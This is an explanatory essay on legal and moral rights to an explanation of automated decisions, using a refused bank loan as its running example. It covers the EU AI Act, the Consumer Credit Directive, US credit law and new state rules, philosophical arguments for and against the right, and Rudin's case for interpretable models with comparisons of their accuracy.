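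The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for the people who use a system and the people it affects. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III. The annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many uses in hiring, education and public benefits.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and any features that help to explain its output. In the loan case, the company that built the model gives this information to the bank. The Act does not require the provider to use an interpretable model or any particular method of explanation.

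Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A loan officer given this job must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore it. The officer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Articles 13 and 14 thus resemble DARPA's early aim of helping expert users trust a system appropriately, and neither entitles the applicant to anything.

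Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Górski notes that legislators added the article late in the drafting, so many papers on explainability overlook it.

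Article 86 is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because the decision need not be solely automated. A loan officer who weighs the model's score along with other evidence still decides partly on the basis of its output. Article 86 also differs in what must be explained, which is the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could describe the role by saying "The model scored the application, and an officer then reviewed the score and the applicant's payslips", and give a main element by saying "The applicant's debt was too high for this loan". It might provide both without revealing how the model calculates scores.

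### Whether the 2026 amendments postponed Article 86

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Apart from one paragraph on guidelines, it postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws regulate.

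The amending regulation neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise reads the amendments as not altering the start date of obligations they do not specifically address.

It is less clear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1, so a bank could argue that its scoring system does not yet legally count as high-risk. An applicant could answer that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to Annex III, and that legislators could have named the article if they had wanted to delay it. The applicant's reading fits the text better, but the bank's is plausible.

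The revised transitional rule in Article 111 could matter for longer. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Since the rule refers to the whole Act except its list of banned practices, it seems to cover Article 86. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could then argue that it owes no explanation under that article even after 2027. The delay also means that deployers may have to explain decisions before Article 13 obliges providers to give them the information they need.

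### The EU's separate rule for consumer credit

Article 86 may matter little for most personal loans, because it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive contains such a right specifically for borrowers. Member states had to apply the directive, through national legislation, from 20 November 2026.

Article 18(8) of the directive applies to any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. As Górski points out, this wording avoids the difficulty in the SCHUFA case, because automated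 processing need only be "involved". The applicant therefore has these rights even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

Górski also finds the content of the right unclear. "Logic" might mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to the effect of each input or the full mathematical formula. Because the directive's wording is close to the GDPR's, he treats the GDPR as an important guide. On that approach, the CJEU's rulings should also apply, so a formula alone would not be enough, and the explanation would have to describe the process the lender actually used.

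Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That seems too broad, since the directive excludes some loans, including home mortgages. An applicant for one of those loans might still need Article 86 if a loan officer made the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions did not apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of AI decisions, but its rule on refused credit is older and in some ways firmer than the EU's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and, since a 1976 amendment, has entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days and either include the reasons or explain how to request them. The rule applies whether the lender relies on a loan officer, a points table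 or a neural network.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they missed the qualifying score, as in "You scored 20 and needed 50", is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

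The required statement is short. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. A letter could comply by giving "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason, if that was a true principal reason. The applicant would learn less from such a letter than from the counterfactual that the CJEU suggested, but the duty covers human decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

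The commentary also describes ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. One is to identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Another uses the average for all applicants instead. These methods are easy to apply when a model awards separate points for each factor. The bank's model in the loan example does not, so the bank would need a method like SHAP, and the principal reasons could then depend on the method and comparison group it chose.

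In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in a circular on complex algorithms. It took the position that a lender could not lawfully use a model for a decision if it could not give specific and accurate reasons for that decision, and that the model's complexity was no excuse. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that did not reflect the real one. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

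The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This left lenders without a clear official account of how the law applies to machine learning, and it suggested that the agency would enforce that interpretation less actively. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, and neither text contains an exception for complex models.

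### New state rules from 2027

Colorado has moved away from requiring reasons. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending, but in May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

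Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the deployer's main duty is to give the affected person a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can ask to see and correct the personal data it used, and can request meaningful human review. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the notice must describe the decision and offer a simple way to request more information about the technology and the data.

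A description of a system's role can leave out the reasons for a decision. An employer could accurately write that software ranked the applicants and that a manager interviewed only the top ten, without showing a rejected applicant why they ranked eleventh. By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the notice, and those rules could require more.

California's privacy regulator has taken an approach closer to the GDPR's. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people must comply with its rules by 1 January 2027. If a person asks, they must explain the logic of the technology, how they used its output and what the outcome was for that person. They must also give notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not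 apply to a decision made by a manager who understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result.

The California rules also allow a business to withhold trade secrets but, unlike EU law, do not require it to submit the disputed information to an authority or court. The California rules will rarely help someone who has been refused a bank loan, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law. That applicant would rely mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

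| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Organisation making a solely automated decision, including some credit agencies | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | Decision subject | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | How to interpret, use and oversee the system | Deployer and its staff | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
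| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | System's role and main elements of the decision | Decision subject | 2 August 2026, but effect before December 2027 is arguable |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of automated processing | Consumer | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Specific principal reasons for refusal | Credit applicant | Since the 1970s |
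| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer | Decision and the technology's role in it | Person with an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| California rules on automated decisions | Business using the technology | Logic, use of the output and outcome | Person who asks | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |

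## The case that people are owed an explanation

The rules on refused credit and other automated decisions entitle people to different things in different places. Several philosophers have argued that a bank morally owes a refused applicant an explanation even where no law requires one. Their reasons differ, and this affects who should receive the explanation and what it should contain.

### Planning around rules and correcting mistakes

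The best-known argument is Vredenburgh's, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, DC, which used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. The fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

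Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view of rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may do. A limit qualifies as a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and does so at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument has five premises:

1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests to those in charge, plan around an institution's rules, and challenge mistakes in applying them.
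2. This interest carries great moral weight when an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it.
3. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten the interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all five claims are true, people have a right to explanation. In the loan case, self-advocacy might mean telling lenders or regulators that student debt should count for less, paying off a credit card before applying, or pointing out that the bank has recorded somebody else's debt as the applicant's.

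The second premise limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. People higher up in a hierarchy can make rules for everyone else, and knowledge of those rules is scattered across the organisation, so outsiders struggle to learn them. A private company can count as unavoidable if it distributes something people need for a fair chance in life, as lenders often do. The argument is not specific to computers and would apply equally to a bank whose staff followed a secret rulebook.

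This right covers two kinds of explanation, neither of which LIME or SHAP produces. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes the rules reward. For a loan, they need to know what makes borrowers likely to repay, which may differ from what would raise a particular model's score. To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.

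An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that a piece of evidence may be enough to challenge a decision, even without an explanation. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the case of Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for a series of low-skill jobs after he took personality tests. Behm never got an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score will probably not know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it may measure trustworthiness badly.

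This reply is convincing if the only alternative is to give the applicant raw evidence, but less so if a competent regulator is already examining the employer's tests. Vredenburgh approves of how US discrimination law demands a justification when there is a suspicious statistical pattern. Whether explanations to individuals protect people better than audits do is therefore partly a question of fact.

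Cost creates a dilemma for the fifth premise. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, a detailed one may be too hard to follow, and tailoring one to every applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving everyone a general account of the rules, along with free experts who can help them use it. In Australia, for example, an automated system estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. This made seasonal workers appear to have a steady income in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and the government sent them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had produced their particular notice.

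The free experts would resemble welfare caseworkers, who can tell a claimant which document is missing and help with an appeal. Vredenburgh supports the claim about cost by pointing to existing legal duties to give reasons. Free experts would cost more than a letter listing four reasons, but Vredenburgh does not estimate how much they would cost in lending or hiring.

### Power that the public can check

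In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) starts from the power of the decision-maker. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power. For example, courts in many parts of the United States have used a tool called COMPAS to inform decisions about detaining people before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

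Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify such power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures, which he calls legitimacy, and have the right to exercise it, which he calls authority. That right comes from being authorised by the people subject to the power. The community must therefore be able to find out whether its decision-makers meet both standards, and it needs explanations to do so.

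Lazar illustrates the point with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables using a secret system that selects people at random and keeps no record. The next day, none of them can prove that they are constables. If one orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order carries authority. He concludes that the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed.

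An explanation that meets Lazar's requirement would cover the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a slight change in the data would reverse the result. It would also identify the people who made the important choices. Lazar thinks decision-makers owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. They need not explain every decision, as long as they could if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. If publishing the details would let people game the system, they can explain it to the public's representatives instead. An institution could therefore meet Lazar's standard without sending a refused applicant anything, which would not satisfy Vredenburgh.

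Lazar's argument applies to some companies more than others. He applies the full standards both to those who act in the public's name, such as tax authorities, and to those who act on the public's behalf, such as online platforms when they enforce copyright law for the state. Most companies act only with the public's permission, and he says the requirements of fair procedure may not apply to them. This probably includes a bank choosing its customers, so his argument is much stronger for a refused welfare payment than for a refused loan.

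A related argument draws on public reason, the idea that laws and political institutions must be justifiable to all reasonable people on grounds they can share, whatever their religion or moral outlook. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) proposes it as a basis for holding those who use algorithms to account. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues from it that the law should require organisations, including banks as well as welfare agencies, to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

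In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) rejects the argument that public reason requires AI to be explainable. He defends the use of lower-risk medical systems that nobody can explain, provided they undergo rigorous performance tests and evaluation by public bodies. The disagreement is largely about whether an organisation must justify each output or only its decision to use the system.

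Lazar would object that a justification can show a decision to be acceptable without showing how the decision-maker reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. But he also allows institutions to explain a whole system instead of individual decisions. A published evaluation that covered the system's rules, data and lines of responsibility might largely satisfy him.

### Whether explanations have value in themselves

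A bank might also owe something to the applicant directly, regardless of what the public can check. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that using opaque systems can violate "duties of consideration" that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. These duties concern how decision-makers form beliefs about a person and how they act on those beliefs. A loan officer who approves a refusal without knowing what the score of 20 reflects might violate these duties even if the applicant would have missed repayments. An explanation written afterwards could not repair this, because the officer would still not have considered the application properly.

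Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust between companies and the people whose data they use. They argue that a company still has obligations after a customer agrees to its terms, because consent is not a single, completed transaction, particularly when the company later puts the data to a different use.

Most arguments for explainable AI treat explanation as a means to something else, such as fairness, trust or accountability. Nathan Colaner accepts that explanations are useful, but argues that they also have intrinsic value because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three separate arguments for this, based on participation, knowledge and self-actualisation.

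Two hypothetical banks make the same correct decisions and reverse the same number on appeal, but only one can explain its decisions. If explanations matter only for their effects, customers have little reason to prefer either bank, whereas on Colaner's view, customers of the bank that cannot explain its decisions still lose something.

Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, has a life that goes very well. Another person makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the second person is more self-determining, and that a community likewise loses some control over itself when it relies on models that nobody understands. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, similarly hold that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency. They warn that if public agencies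 use inscrutable predictions, people may be able to explain less and less of public life.

Explanations could have intrinsic value even if they rarely change decisions, but not if they are false. A convincing letter that misdescribes the model gives a loan applicant no knowledge and shows them little respect. Intrinsic value also doesn't establish a right to an explanation, since something good in itself can still matter less than other goods, such as lending to more people who would repay.

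### Objections to the right

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would promote fairness and autonomy, but doubts that automated systems can provide the kind these goals require. Such an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, and it may be impossible to tell what did when the model is complex. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, offer a partial reply in their review of the debate. Counterfactual explanations are easy to generate and, under certain conditions, do identify what made the difference.

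Taylor also argues that knowing which factor made a difference to a decision is sometimes not enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank might care about this because a loan history indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth, which seems less fair. The applicant can't tell which without knowing the bank's reason for using that factor. Taylor thinks it makes no sense to ask an automated system for its reasons.

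But the applicant can ask the bank. Vredenburgh places the duty on decision-makers, who must say why a rule is appropriate. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly argues that administrative law is concerned with how well the stated reasons justify the decision, not whether they motivated anybody. Taylor anticipates part of this reply and says that organisations usually keep their own reasons secret too. But the law can forbid this secrecy. The objection is harder to answer when the model found the pattern itself and nobody at the bank knows why loan history predicts repayment.

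Taylor also objects that the explanations would burden institutions with far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries and bank managers, and recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*. They consider three rights: to an explanation of a particular decision, to an explanation based on public reason, and to an explanation of a whole decision-making system. They argue that, in most cases, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy.

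Vredenburgh's right avoids that last criticism because it also covers human bureaucracies. The burden is also less new in lending than elsewhere, since US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals for decades. The claim that the right is superfluous is more serious, because it challenges the premise that explanations work better than the alternatives. An audit of average error rates would probably miss a single applicant with somebody else's debt on file, but a right to see and correct the file would let the applicant find and fix the error without any explanation of the model.

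Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. Institutions that do not explain their decisions are unlikely to produce the evidence needed to test whether these cases are rare.

According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo objected in 2025 that most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. Counterfactual explanations are easier, since children typically learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events could have gone differently. Most applicants could understand "With average debt, you would have got the loan", but they still might not know whether the bank was right to give debt so much weight. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to help them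 judge this, so the objection does not defeat the right to an explanation as long as somebody pays for the experts. It does count against any law that requires only a letter.

According to Huang and Grote's summary, Dishaw argued in 2025 that the interest in self-advocacy is not enough to establish a right to explanation, which needs a more basic justification. One reason to agree is that some people cannot use an explanation. An applicant who cannot appeal and will never borrow again has little left to advocate for, but may still feel entitled to know why the bank refused. Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The duties that Grant and colleagues describe could provide the more basic justification, and they are compatible with Vredenburgh's argument. Self-advocacy would then explain why many people need an explanation,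 but it would not be the only reason people deserve one.

### Should AI face a stricter standard than people?

Human decisions are often hard to explain too. A loan officer may refuse someone on a hunch, then sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) reviews evidence of such problems and argues that AI is often no worse. It suggests that people may demand so much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are.

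Zerilli and colleagues argue that an algorithm's decision needs an explanation that gives reasons, but not one that describes the algorithm's internal architecture. People similarly explain what they did by referring to their beliefs and aims, and nobody expects a loan officer to describe the activity of neurons. "The applicant's debt made missed repayments likely" could be enough from either the officer or the model.

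Psychological research reported in The Psychologist supports the claim about overestimation, finding that people deceive themselves about how well they understand human decision-makers. The researchers warn that holding a more accurate algorithm to a higher standard than a less accurate human may be impractical and could harm social welfare. But the magazine adds that somebody first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate, including in fields such as hiring, healthcare and punishment.

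In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They say their arguments have direct implications for automated transport.

Others deny that the two kinds of opacity are equivalent. Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that giving a reason often changes how people behave afterwards. A loan officer who tells one applicant "Your debt was too high" has some incentive to treat the next applicant with the same debt the same way. The statement is partly a commitment, so it is a more reliable guide to the officer's later decisions. Current explanation methods do not have this effect on the model. If LIME attributes a refusal to debt, the model still scores later applicants exactly as before.

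*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that shared social norms help people make sense of each other's decisions, even when decision-makers cannot state their reasons. An applicant can guess at a loan officer's habits and prejudices, but someone with no technical training has much less basis for interpreting a model's decision when it rests on a correlation among hundreds of inputs.

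Lazar and Maclure both think that comparing a brain with a neural network leaves out the institution in which people make decisions. A loan officer works with written policies, records, colleagues and managers, and someone else can review the decision after a complaint. Institutions can therefore explain human decisions by describing the procedure, the evidence and who had authority, without examining anyone's private motives. This answers the claim that human decisions are hopelessly opaque. But a bank that uses AI can also keep records and assign responsibility, so the argument does not by itself support a double standard for humans and AI. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard for public agencies. The agency would remain fully responsible for a decision however it was produced, and people could question it in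 ordinary language.

Zerilli and colleagues are right about what the applicant should receive. A refusal letter that gave two true reasons would be more useful than one that listed a model's weights. A manager can check a loan officer's reasons by questioning the officer and looking at the file, but checking the reasons given for a model's output may require access to the model and tests on many altered applications. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake at every branch. It is therefore reasonable to hold explanations of human and model decisions to the same standard, but to demand more technical evidence for the explanation when a model made the decision.

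### What follows if a model cannot be explained

Taylor treats the difficulty of explaining complex models as a reason to doubt the right to an explanation. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1* (2024) concludes instead that institutions should not use an algorithm where the stakes are high if nobody can explain its decisions.

On Vredenburgh's account, a right to an explanation limits what decision-makers may do, so a bank that cannot explain its neural network can comply by using a points table instead. The right would be impossible to satisfy only if every acceptable way of making the decision were equally opaque. If it were simply a right to receive an explanation, it would be empty whenever giving one was impossible.

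Vredenburgh would allow some opaque systems, because some complex models are accurate and help distribute benefits fairly. The right to an explanation rules them out when a high-stakes decision harms people or distributes things they are entitled to, and they cannot learn how to comply with the rules. For other benefits, such as a job that many people want, a more abstract explanation may be enough if it leaves all candidates equally well placed to compete. On Vredenburgh's reading, US law requires lenders to explain every refusal because it treats credit as an entitlement.

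A ban could still do too much harm. If a points table predicted repayment much less accurately than a neural network, a bank using the table might refuse many people who would have repaid, and they could reasonably object to a right that had this effect. The objection would not apply if the two were about equally accurate. The moral argument cannot show which is true of lending.

It may also be too early to call complex models unexplainable. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations with the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules but still explains how gases behave in many conditions. A simplified account of a model can likewise be true if the details it omits would not change what the person needed to do differently, though it can be wrong when those details matter.

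Parts of the moral claim do not depend on LIME, SHAP or any other account of the model's calculations. A bank can say who approved the model, what data the developer trained it on, why the pass mark is 50 and which facts about the applicant it used. Even if every post-hoc method failed, Lazar's argument would support disclosing such facts when a public body uses AI, and Vredenburgh's would support telling the refused applicant the general rules and the reasons for them. Neither argument would justify sending the applicant a possibly false explanation of their score.

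Vredenburgh also regards the right to an explanation as one measure among several. A welfare claimant who learns why an agency refused a payment can do little about it without a way to appeal, and an appeals process helps little if people cannot tell whether they have grounds to use it. Sometimes it is better to reduce the need for explanations. If banks had to use several different scoring models, for example, an applicant whom one model rejected might do better under another, and the reason for the first rejection would matter less.

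## The case for requiring models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, organisations should use an interpretable model rather than building one that nobody can follow and explaining it afterwards. In her view, a bank should start with something like a points table, not turn to one only when it cannot explain its neural network.

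Rudin uses "black box" both for a model that is too complicated to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. She thinks COMPAS, the risk tool used in many US courts, is only the second kind. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

If a post-hoc explanation matched a bank's model for every possible applicant, it would produce the same score as the model each time, so the bank could score people with the explanation and discard the model. Any explanation that doesn't always match the model must be wrong for some possible applicants. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and applicants cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

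The loan example has a perfect explanation because it involves only two levels of income and two of debt:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 60 |
| Applicant's income instead of average income | −10 |
| Applicant's debt instead of average debt | −15 |
| Both together | a further −15 |

The refused applicant gets 60 − 10 − 15 − 15 = 20. The table also gives the correct scores for the other three combinations, so the bank no longer needs its original model for applicants like these. A loan officer can check the result on paper.

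Rudin's argument is weaker against partial explanations, such as the statement about average debt, which is true of the bank's model but could not replace it. Partial explanations of complex models can also be accurate enough to use. For *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the US research centre FinRegLab tested four credit card models, ranging from a simple formula to a neural network with several hundred inputs. The best explanation tools picked out inputs that, when changed, affected predictions more than random or closely correlated inputs did. The worst tools sometimes picked out inputs that moved predictions in unexpected directions, and no tool was best for every regulatory task. A lender that chooses its tool carefully may therefore be able to identify the main reasons for a refusal, even without a complete account of the model.

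### How a program builds a readable model

People wrote early points tables by hand, but a program can now choose the rules or points from data. One method that Rudin describes searches a family of simple models, *F*, for the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies case }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the *n* past cases that the model *f* gets wrong. The second is a penalty for length. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because there are so many possible models, and many organisations lack staff who know how to do it.

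One of Rudin's examples is a score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds a point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for arrests under local ordinances and one for being aged 18 to 24. It subtracts a point for being aged 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which means a 73.1 per cent risk. A 42-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, which means a 26.9 per cent risk. Anyone can see from the arithmetic that the whole difference comes from age.

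Another program produced a model with three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that because the COMPAS forms are so long, more than half will contain an error if staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries.

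### The rule Rudin proposes

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were at the same task. Even this would change what developers do, because according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

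The stricter rule would hurt companies that charge for predictions from secret models. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then release to the public. She concedes that too broad a rule could discourage companies from taking part where machine learning would benefit society.

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) make a similar argument to policymakers in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They call post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and complain that policies rarely distinguish them from models that are interpretable from the start. They want governments to define "no-go" zones, based on the type of use and its impact, where organisations could not rely on post-hoc explanations.

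Witzel is chief executive of PolyML, an AI company, and her co-authors are its chief data scientist and chief technology officer. In the paper, they promote PolyML's own method, which picks out a few inputs, usually three to seven, before a developer builds a model of any type. They say this makes it possible to build an interpretable model every time. But someone can know a model's inputs without knowing how it combines them. Even the three-input neural network that Wachter and colleagues built was too complex to follow. The case for no-go zones does not depend on PolyML's method, but governments should not rely on the paper's claim that a readable model is always available.

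### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She notes that a well-known chart of the trade-off, in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, was not based on data. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team made much larger gains by reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

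*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), another FinRegLab study, is the most detailed recent comparison for lending. It used US credit records to predict defaults on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Its traditional models used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It compared them with XGBoost, a machine-learning method, which combined 1,414 decision trees. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, logistic regression ranked the one who repaid as safer 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent for XGBoost.

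This small difference affects many people. Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that limits its loss rate to 3 per cent:

| Consumers | Approved with logistic regression | Approved with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Low to moderate income | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Black and Hispanic | 56.7% | 60.2% |
| Older negative entries on credit record | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| No negative entries | 90.8% | 90.7% |

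At 2023 levels of lending, the overall increase would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages. XGBoost also approved fewer people who went on to default. For lenders willing to accept higher losses, the increase in approvals shrank or disappeared, but XGBoost reduced the number of approved defaulters by more. A bank that had to use logistic regression would therefore turn away some people who would have repaid, especially people with old problems on their credit record.

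However, this difference may not be due to readability, because Zhao and Cochran did not test any of the newer interpretable models. They also set up XGBoost to predict as well as possible, without the limits banks often impose. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, both large lenders, supported the publication.

Newer methods recover some of the difference. *findr* (2026) combines a readable formula with a neural network that corrects it. On two of the eight credit-related datasets tested, Taiwan and GMSC, the formula alone missed useful patterns, and the combination recovered much of the neural network's advantage. The method also measures how often the formula alone would have led to the same decision. When the formula would have led to a different decision, it cannot fully explain the result.

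*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and complex models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. XGBoost scored higher than the best readable model on six of them, by between 0.004 and 0.064, and slightly lower on the seventh. These figures count the paper's specially designed neural network as readable. If only logistic regression and decision trees count, XGBoost scored higher on all seven, by between 0.015 and 0.19. The performance lost by requiring a readable model therefore depends heavily on which models count as readable.

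How well a readable model performs also depends on which one a developer tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, which includes predicting whether someone will default on a loan, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. If one readable model gives a bank poor results, another may still work well.

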